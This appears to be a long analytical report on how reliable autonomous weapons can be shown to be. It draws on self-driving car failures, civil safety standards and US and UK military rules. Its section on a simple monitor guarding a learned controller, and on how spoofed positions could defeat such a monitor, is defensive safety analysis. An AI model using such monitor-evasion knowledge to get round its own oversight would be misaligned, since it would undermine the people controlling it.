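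Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% lower than human drivers, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that they were safer at all. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace it would need more than 20 more years. It would also keep changing the software during that time, so the older miles would become weaker and weaker evidence about the current version.

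### Failures that crash rates did not reveal

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's regulator said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide and issued a recall while still working on a remedy. The company reported no collisions from the closed lanes.

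A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, then had a collision. A fault in shared software affects every car that runs it. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

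Waymo's cars had also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The company finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked, since most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions in these cases either.

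A fleet can therefore have a very low crash rate and still repeatedly do something dangerous. Passing a school bus counts in the crash statistics only if the car hits something. Waymo's comparison left out freeways, so its good record on city streets doesn't show how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. Similarly, a weapon could do well in every engagement so far while its software mislabelled ambulances that were out of range. People would notice the error only if someone checked how the software labelled objects, as well as what the weapon shot at.

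Another failure occurred because Waymo's cars all relied on remote operators. During a power cut in San Francisco, the cars stopped and blocked streets while they waited for help, according to an interview in Physics Today with Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot. Remote staff normally help a car when it meets an unusual situation, so Waymo's safety record includes their help. A drone would have to operate without such help if the enemy jammed its communications.

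### Cummings's argument

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that weapons with learned components will have the same kinds of failure as cars. She sorted crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that is not there and another car hits it from behind | 50% |
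| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection of a real object | 10% |
| Bad plan despite correct detection | 7% |

Her main example of an unexpected action is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath, where it had no sensors. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its cameras had detected her and its motion sensors had registered the impact, but the software did not infer that she was under the car.

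According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only missed detections and bad plans, which together caused 17% of the crashes. The other two causes became apparent after the cars went into service. Developers who test a weapon only in simulation may therefore never discover its most important faults. Weapons also act too fast for people to supervise each step, so people have to certify them beforehand. She wants governments to build physical test ranges, agree on test procedures and share the results. She does not recommend a ban, because civilian products use the same AI.

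The 50% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cummings infers false detections largely from other cars hitting the self-driving ones from behind. That happens in about 30% of human crashes too, often because the following driver is not paying attention. The share of these collisions can also rise because other kinds of crash become rarer. In Waymo's data to June 2026, front-to-rear collisions made up about half of its crashes with injuries, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Yet Waymo had 48% fewer of them than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Other crashes, such as those at intersections, fell even more.

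Cummings writes that researchers had long known that sensors could detect objects that did not exist, so false detections were not entirely unforeseen. But road use seems to have revealed how often this mattered, which simulation had failed to establish. Part of her case against generative AI in weapons is out of date, since it relies on GPT-4's poor spatial reasoning and on models' unreliable mathematics. The best current models are much better at mathematics, though they still misread images.

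### How far weapons resemble cars

Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons both recognise objects with cameras, radar or lasers, and both meet situations missing from their training data. The comparison is therefore strongest for perception in ordinary surroundings. If low sun or a shadow can make a car brake when nothing is in the way, a weapon's camera may also detect something that isn't there. Tests on a physical range can reveal such errors more reliably than a simulator.

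A test range would probably be less effective at exposing the second group of failures. The Cruise accident depended on a chain of events that nobody had planned. Someone usually decides what will happen on a test range, so the test can leave out the same surprises as a simulation. Engineers could reduce this problem by inviting independent teams to deceive the weapon in any way they liked, without telling its makers beforehand.

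Self-driving cars also accumulate operating experience faster than all but a few weapons. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, while American Patriot missile batteries fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 Iraq war. Small drones in Ukraine are an exception, with hundreds of thousands of strikes a year, but people choose most of their targets.

Militaries could gather more evidence by running recognition software without letting it fire. Suppose a ship's system labelled 100,000 passing airliners in peacetime, and the crew checked every label against flight records. If none was wrong, and the sightings were independent, the rate of mistaking airliners for missiles in those conditions would be below about 3 in 100,000. Self-driving cars do something similar on every trip, because they have to label pedestrians whether or not a collision is likely.

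But even this record would come from peacetime. Road workers do not try to trick a Waymo, and a fault that the company repairs usually stays rare unless the repair fails. In war, an opponent looks for the remaining faults. CSIS notes that recognition software in Ukraine needs constant new data from the battlefield because the Russians keep changing how they hide. A low error rate from last year may have been measured against tactics that the enemy has since abandoned.

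Reporting rules differ too. American law requires companies to report crashes of driverless cars, but IIHS still had to discard about a quarter of the reports and could calculate a rate for only one company. Cummings points out that airlines solved many early problems with automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, whereas militaries rarely disclose how their AI performs. To compile a usable record of an autonomous weapon, a military would have to log every activation, including those in which it did not fire, and establish afterwards what each selected object was.

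## Civil safety standards: what they demand of software and AI

A field record exists only after a system has entered service, so industries whose failures can kill people also use standards that set out the evidence a manufacturer needs beforehand. One tradition limits how often a system may fail and the other requires developers to work more carefully the more harm a failure could do, but learned components cause problems for both.

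### Limits on failure rates

IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies across many industries to electronic safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function is needed at most once a year, its level limits the probability that it fails to act. If it is needed more often or all the time, the level limits dangerous failures per hour.

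| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The equipment makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs publish these limits. The two columns are consistent because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. A function that gets one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten will fail about once in 88,000 hours, close to the SIL 1 limit in the last column. SIL 4 requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as below 10⁻⁵, which is the strict end of the range.

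Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the risk. Suppose a weapon has a cut-off that blocks any shot outside an approved area. If the recognition software would order such a shot once every two years, and the navy accepts one getting through every 1,000 years, the cut-off may fail on no more than one demand in 500, which requires SIL 2.

Aviation's best-known limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators started from the accident record of large aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. As the aviation training company Sassofia (2024) explains, the regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours.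 The American rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, adds that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

### Levels of care in development

Airliner software follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, such as checking that every requirement is accurate and that tests cover it.

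| Level | Worst effect of failure | Limit for the system, per flight hour | Objectives | What tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
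| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No code coverage required |

The third column lists limits on failures of the aircraft's systems. These limits come from the aviation safety rules, not from DO-178C. A software level does not represent any failure rate.

Two of the methods matter most for learned components. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, because code that leads back to no requirement may do something nobody asked for. They must also measure which parts of the code their tests run.

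The ship's program fires only if the label is "missile", the distance is below ten kilometres and the hold switch is off. Level B requires only two tests of this decision, one that ends in a shot and one that does not. Level A requires four, one in which all three conditions hold and the program fires, and three in which a single condition fails and the program must not fire. If a programmer had left out the check on the hold switch, the level A test with the switch on would reveal the mistake, while the two tests for level B might not.

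DO-178C gives software no failure probability for two reasons. Software does not wear out, so the statistics used for valves and circuits do not apply to it, and testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. IEC 61508 treats software similarly. The software company itemis explains that the figures in the SIL table apply to random hardware failures, and that each level also sets requirements for the development process. The two standards therefore differ less over software than they seem to. But itemis goes too far in denying that probabilities are useful for assessing software faults, as the statistical tests at Sizewell B showed.

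### How good a substitute careful development is

The best argument for DO-178C is the safety record of airliners, which Daniels and Tudor cited. But that record doesn't show how much each level contributes. Levels A and B differ by two objectives, stricter coverage and more independent checking, while the allowed failure rates for the systems they apply to differ by a factor of 100. Nobody has shown by measurement that the extra work makes software failures a hundred times rarer.

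A careful process also depends on judging the danger correctly at the start. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its specification required, but Boeing had rated the failure as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and react within seconds. It had also let the software rely on one sensor at a time.

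Careful development is therefore good evidence that code meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. The airliner record also comes from decades of similar products, trained pilots who can often take over, and companies that share fault reports. A weapon maker can use the same process for the program that reads the hold switch and expect few coding errors. But it can't cite the airliner record as evidence for its own software, especially software that has to recognise targets.

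### What breaks with learned components

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus and the electronics company Collins Aerospace. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describes the problem from the industry's perspective.

Traceability is the first demand that a neural network fails to meet. No single weight represents fog, for example, or can be traced to a requirement, so a reviewer cannot find the part of the network that meets a requirement or spot a part that does something the requirements don't call for.

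Measuring test coverage also fails for neural networks. One test of the ship's program leaves some outcomes untried, so the tester can see what to try next. A network runs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A stricter measure might count the combinations of active (above zero) and inactive units. But a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰¹), and even testing every one would leave most images untried.

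These failures remove the main reasons for trusting the process. For conventional code, a reviewer can argue that the requirements are sound, that the code contains nothing beyond them and that tests have run all of it. For a neural network, the reviewer can rely only on its performance on test data. Newer standards have therefore had to reintroduce error rates into software assessment.

### The newer standards and their status

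Some of these documents are still drafts. The aviation standard has a target date of 31 December 2026, after an earlier target of June, according to the working group's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). A final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026).

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Published in 2022 |
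| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a step below a full standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions in any industry | Published in January 2024 as a report, without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, with requirements | Draft, in several parts |
| UL 4600 | Assurance cases for driverless vehicles | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 |
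| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Draft |
| European aviation guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Second issue 2024; third issue proposed in June 2026 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Electronic safety functions in general | Final vote closed, not yet published |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part of a car works as designed, such as braking hard for a shadow. Older car standards dealt with faults, and this case has none. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for the conditions that trigger a hazard, then improve the sensor, change the software or restrict where the car may drive. They test known situations directly and look for unknown ones by driving in varied surroundings. The Cruise accident, in which a car dragged a pedestrian it had failed to locate,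 was a hazardous situation that the developers had not known about beforehand.

No amount of driving can uncover every unknown hazard. By the 3/n rule, a million varied trips without a new hazard support only the claim that fewer than about three trips in a million would reveal one. A weapon's developers would also have to find such hazards before the enemy did.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) applies this thinking to learned components in cars. It builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. Developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the system after release.

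TR 5469 classifies AI by whether existing safety methods can handle it. Class I software can meet existing standards. Class II software cannot fully meet them, but engineers know of other methods that could fill the gap. For class III, nobody has identified adequate methods. A draft of the new IEC 61508, described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I, and class II if developers also follow TS 22440. It provides no way for class III software to comply, though the computer that runs it can still have a SIL. A network that distinguishes combatants from civilians would probably belong in class III, because its developers cannot define what counts as a combatant in terms of the image.

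### Assurance cases

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, requires the maker of a driverless vehicle to write an assurance case that covers a long list of hazards and questions set out in the standard. An independent assessor then looks for flaws in the case. The standard does not set a failure rate or prescribe a fixed way of working.

Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must be true, such as "the car stops for school buses". The evidence might be 3,000 test encounters without a failure. The argument is the reason those tests support the claim about cars on real streets, such as that they covered the types of bus, lighting and road the cars will meet. For AI agents in military command systems, Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest element. They reviewed 240 testing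 practices and concluded that the results can satisfy every procedure without showing how the system will behave in use. They still think narrow claims are possible, with limits on the mission and a date or event after which the evidence expires.

UL 4600 also calls for indicators that show whether the claims still hold once the vehicles are in service. One such indicator would be the number of times a car has passed a stopped school bus, which would have revealed Waymo's problem from the first incident.

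Assurance cases have a weakness because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. An independent assessor reduces this danger only if the assessor has the time and authority to reject the case.

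### Machine learning in aviation

The draft aviation standard, called ARP6983 by the American engineering body SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, adds a stage for learned components before the usual software process. Developers state what the network must do and in which conditions, collect separate data for training and testing, train the network and measure its performance. They then have to show that it performs as well on the aircraft's own computer, because lower numerical precision can change a model's output.

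SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. This is a large change from DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the American regulator, is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants figures for each network's expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and for the confidence in the error estimate.

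The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. EASA, the European regulator, has also said it will at first reject learned components at levels A and B. In the first American example, Collins replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small network and had it assessed at the less critical level D, because the network only advises a pilot.

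Some arithmetic shows why the committee stopped at C. Suppose a network labels ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and any wrong label could cause a major failure. To meet the system limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour, it could mislabel only about one image in 3.6 billion. Good recognition networks mislabel about one in a hundred. Combining successive images helps, but less than one might expect, because a network that mislabels one image of an object often mislabels the next.

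An unintended engagement can kill many people. In an airliner, a failure that did so would count as hazardous or catastrophic. A manufacturer could not use the coming standard for a network that could cause such a failure.

EASA also grades AI by how much it decides. In EASA (2026), level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the head of training at a flight school, who says EASA expects no approval before 2050 for systems whose decisions people cannot override. A drone that picks its own target after losing contact would be such a system. The 2050 date is a forecast, not a legal limit.

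The civil standards also provide little guidance on enemies. The new IEC 61508 calls for analysts to consider malicious acts when they list hazards, but leaves protection against them to other standards. The first issue of the aviation standard does not cover information security. Even a full set of computer-security rules would not cover an opponent who paints a truck to look like an ambulance.

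### A simple monitor for a complex controller

If nobody can show that a learned component is reliable enough, engineers can try to make the system safe without relying on it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) lists this approach among the uses of AI in safety work, describing a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI. A common design has a learned controller, a much simpler fallback controller, and a monitor that switches from one to the other.

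Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must never go below 20 metres. The fallback does only one thing, which is to stop the descent and climb. The system works as follows:

1. Instruments that the learned controller does not use measure the drone's height and its speed of descent, v.
2. The monitor calculates how much height the drone would lose if the fallback took over now.
3. If the drone has no more than that height to spare above 20 metres, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and the fallback climbs.
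4. The learned controller gets control back once the drone is well clear of the limit.

The calculation has to assume the worst. Let τ be the longest delay before the fallback takes effect, including the wait for the monitor's next check. During that time the learned controller might still accelerate the drone downwards at its maximum rate, d. The fallback then slows the descent at a rate a. With an allowance ε for measurement errors, the height needed is

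vτ + ½dτ² + (v + dτ)²/(2a) + ε.

The first two terms are the height lost during the delay. The third is the distance the drone needs to stop from v + dτ, its speed of descent when the delay ends. With a descent of 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds, both accelerations at 5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 3 metres, the total is 2 + 0.1 + 12.1 + 3, or 17.2 metres. The fallback must take over at a height of 37.2 metres. At 20 metres per second the drone needs a margin of 51.2 metres, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

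This proof that the drone stays above 20 metres does not depend on the learned controller's weights, so it holds even if the controller is badly trained, meets fog or gives different outputs on every run. The monitor and fallback may need only a few dozen lines of code, which developers can trace, test to level A and verify mathematically. By contrast, Khatiri and colleagues' alarm for erratic flight is itself a trained network, and it missed some of the unsafe flights.

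The proof still rests on physical assumptions. A damaged motor might not have enough power for the climb, and an altimeter error larger than the allowance would invalidate the calculation. Parts shared by the learned controller and the monitor matter most. Suppose the controller would take the drone below its minimum height once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails to prevent this one time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the drone goes too low once in a million hours. If both use the same altimeter, and it gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, the drone goes too low about eleven times as often.

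A cautious monitor also reduces performance, because it keeps the drone out of places where the learned controller could have flown safely, and frequent takeovers may ruin the mission. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not lower a learned component's level merely because it sits inside a larger system, so the manufacturer has to show that the monitor contains the component's failures. The approach has worked in practice on American F-16 fighters, which since 2014 have carried a system that takes over from the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground. It has saved several lives.

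### Why target recognition is harder to monitor

The height monitor works because checking the answer is much easier than producing it. Flying a good route through a valley is difficult, but an altimeter and one line of arithmetic show whether the drone is too low. No instrument measures whether a person is a combatant. A monitor that checked the network's label would have to solve the same problem as the network, and a second network used as the monitor may make the same mistakes.

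The drone also has a safe action, since climbing is nearly always better than hitting the ground. The equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire. Holding fire is usually right for a drone searching for trucks, which can return or crash in an empty field, but on a ship with a missile 20 seconds away, it may mean the loss of the crew. Which error is worse depends on whether the object is a missile, so the monitor would have to determine that first.

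The height monitor can tolerate mistakes by the learned controller because it intervenes while the drone can still recover. A shot cannot be undone, so a monitor on a gun has to catch any mistake before the first shot.

A monitor can still enforce limits that are easy to measure. It can block shots outside an approved area, after a set time or beyond a set number of rounds, and it can require a target to move faster than any car. These limits reduce the number of harmless objects the weapon could attack, which raises the share of correct selections even though the labels are no more accurate, as in the earlier drone example. A verified area limit can keep the weapon where harmless objects are few, provided people judged the area correctly and civilians have not moved into it since.

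A minimum target speed would protect people on foot and in cars, but not a fast jet such as the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. The area limit depends on knowing where the weapon is, so an enemy who sends false satellite signals could cause a correctly working monitor to allow a shot in the wrong place. Checking the position in a second way, such as by comparing the ground below with stored images, would make this harder.

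## Military rules and audits: what they demand of autonomous weapons

Civil standards contain little about enemies, and the first aviation standard for machine learning will not cover networks whose mistakes could kill many people. Military rules have to cover both. In the United States, the two main documents are MIL-STD-882E, a general safety standard, and Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The standard defines how engineers grade a danger and how much work each grade requires. The directive lists what a weapon's makers must demonstrate and whose approval they need. Neither document sets a maximum rate of unintended engagements.

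### How the safety standard grades a danger

MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), applies to all military equipment, from trucks to missiles. Engineers list a system's hazards, which are conditions that could lead to unintentional death, injury or damage, and give each one a severity and a probability. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could put three people in hospital, cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. The two grades together give a risk level:

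| Probability | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

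A hazard that could kill someone therefore never falls below medium risk unless engineers eliminate it.

Most of the figures come from an optional appendix, and each program chooses what to count. Suppose a launcher has a hardware fault that sends a missile the wrong way once in 2,000 firings. A program that counts per firing would rate the hazard as remote and the risk as serious. A program that counts over a launcher's lifetime of 100 firings would find about a 5% chance of at least one such failure, and would rate the hazard as probable and the risk as high. The standard requires programs to document their definitions, so a reader can at least see which count they used.

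The standard also ranks the remedies. The best is a design without the hazard, followed by a design that makes it rarer or less harmful, then safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. In 1991, while the corrected software was on its way to Dhahran, the Army's protection against Patriot's clock error was a message about "very long run times", a remedy near the bottom of this list.

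### Why software gets a different grade

For software, the standard replaces probability with control. Its reason is that the probability of failure of a single software function is very hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers instead ask how much control the software has over dangerous equipment, and combine the answer with the severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5:

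| Control category | What the software does | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no assured chance for a person or device to intervene safely | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
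| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not have to act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no further safety work.

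"Autonomous" means something different here than in Directive 3000.09. An engine controller can belong to category 1 even though it never selects a target.

### Grading a ship's automatic firing function

Take the program that fires a ship's interceptors in automatic mode, and the hazard that it shoots at an airliner:

1. The severity is catastrophic, because the airliner's passengers could die.
2. The program launches without approval. An operator can stop it, but only seconds may pass between the label "missile" and the launch, so the designers cannot count on that. The control category is 1.
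3. Category 1 and catastrophic severity give an index of 1, the most demanding.

Suppose the navy requires an operator to approve each shot. This alone should not reduce the work required. The program's command now needs someone else to complete it, which fits part of category 3 and would change the index from 1 to 2. But category 3 also requires several independent safeguards. When a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the people approving the shot relied on the computer's label, so their decision was not an independent check. If the navy's operator sees only such a label and has a few seconds to respond, category 2 is a better description and the index stays at 1.

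The index is less useful for the recognition software that supplies the label. This software also gets an index of 1, because the firing program acts on its output, so the standard requires its most rigorous work on it. But reading a neural network's code does not show how the network will label an airliner in fog. Learned components cause the same problem for DO-178C.

The standard does not forbid a program from skipping the work, but if the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the program must record a high risk. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the missing tasks or request formal acceptance of the risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, only the military service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk, and a representative of the future users must agree. The standard therefore controls who takes responsibility for a dangerous weapon, but does not prevent that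 person from accepting the risk.

### Which edition is in force

The department has amended the 2012 text once. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, it issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. The plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon's attack after launch. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and listed measures against it among the examples of requirements a program should identify. Hales describes the remaining edits as minor, and none of those listed changed the grading method.

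A larger revision has been under way for years. A working group of the armed services first looked for a civilian replacement among 31 standards. It found only one serious candidate, which it rejected partly because that standard had no compulsory risk matrix and too little guidance on hazards that involve hardware, software and people together. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that the group had identified 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. If the department approved a revision, the Air Force would publish it as MIL-STD-882F. There is no sign that it has done so. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended edition as the most current.

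### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 applies specifically to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and refers to MIL-STD-882E for general safety. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, who led the group that drafted the original. Its main technical demands are:

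- Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
- The design must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.
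- After a change to the weapon, testers must check that its critical safety features still work.
- Operators need training, clear information on what the weapon is doing, and a clear way to switch it on and off.

The first demand goes beyond the civil standards, none of which requires tests against an enemy who adapts. The third treats the probability of a failure separately from its consequences, which matters for a swarm. A cap of ten rounds per drone limits the damage from a wrong label, even though it doesn't make a wrong label less likely.

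The directive does not say how improbable an unintended engagement must be, so two review panels could look at the same test results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rule. The directive could reasonably leave out a single figure, since none would suit both a ship's gun and a drone searching for tanks, and still require each program to set its own limit for a stated operating envelope and show by testing that the weapon meets it. Each limit would also have to specify what to count, because the same two Patriot accidents gave an error rate of either 18% of engagements or one in 20,500 friendly flights.

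Retesting learned components is harder than the directive's wording suggests. The directive requires testers to repeat earlier tests and look for new operating states, such as a new way to get from "hold" to "fire". These checks suit conventional code, where a change usually affects a limited part of the program. But retraining a network can change any of the labels it assigns without changing the list of states. Repeating the old tests would reveal only mistakes on the old images, so testers would also need new images.

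### Senior review and its exceptions

Some weapons also need approval from three of the department's most senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

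As Lawfare explains, the directive only determines which systems need this extra scrutiny. It does not ban any type of weapon. Many people have misunderstood the policy. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

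The exceptions cover most of the weapons in use. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, if they are designed to engage objects rather than people. Similar exceptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

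These exceptions include the air-defence systems with the worst public accident record. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis usually operate with an operator's approval or as supervised defences. They still have to meet the directive's testing requirements, but the three officials do not have to review them. The drafters had good reason to make this exception, since a ship may have only seconds to respond, but it means the review applies mainly to new kinds of weapon, about which there is little evidence, rather than to the kind that has shot down friendly aircraft.

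It is unclear how often the department has used the review procedure. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for those that did. In both cases, there is no public record from which to judge whether the review catches unreliable weapons.

### An overdue update and a disputed definition

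On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available, though the department may have replaced it internally. Congress may also act. A Senate panel approved its own provisions in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

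A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon drew public attention to the directive's definitions. Just Security argued that they need clarifying rather than replacing, and gave the example of a drone swarm. A commander sends the swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because a person chose this specific group. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose or selecting new targets themselves.

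The answer affects reliability as well as paperwork. In the first case, the software only has to find tanks that a person has already identified as the enemy's. In the second, it also has to tell them apart from any other tanks and tractors in the area, and the share of correct selections depends on how many of those there are. A clearer rule could make the commander's choice expire after a set time or distance.

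CSIS wants a broader change that would extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that could select and engage targets without an operator. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, but in practice people apply the definition to the drone or missile. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and chooses which drone will strike could also fit the definition.

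This would close a gap, because dividing the work between a command program and a simple drone could otherwise leave the most important decision outside the rules. But the paper also suggests covering any military software agent whose actions can lead to destruction. That could include a program that only schedules fuel deliveries for bombers, and three senior officials could not usefully review every program of that kind. It is more practical to cover only software that selects and engages targets.

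The directive's central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, has no fixed meaning either. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the appropriate level changes with the circumstances. Just Security describes setting that level as a calculation of risk, based on the weapon's task, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. Applying the policy therefore requires evidence about reliability, because nobody can judge how much supervision a weapon needs without knowing how it fails.

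### The British approach

The United Kingdom asks similar questions but relies more on argument than on a matrix. Under its defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, a contractor must provide an assurance case focused on safety, which the British call a safety case. It must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. JSP 936, a set of rules for AI from 2024, requires projects to assess ethical as well as technical risks and makes senior officers responsible for the use of AI in their part of the ministry.

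British policy also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as flexible as the American one. In 2024 the government declined a parliamentary committee's request for an official definition of autonomous weapons, and so has avoided the argument over which weapons count as autonomous.

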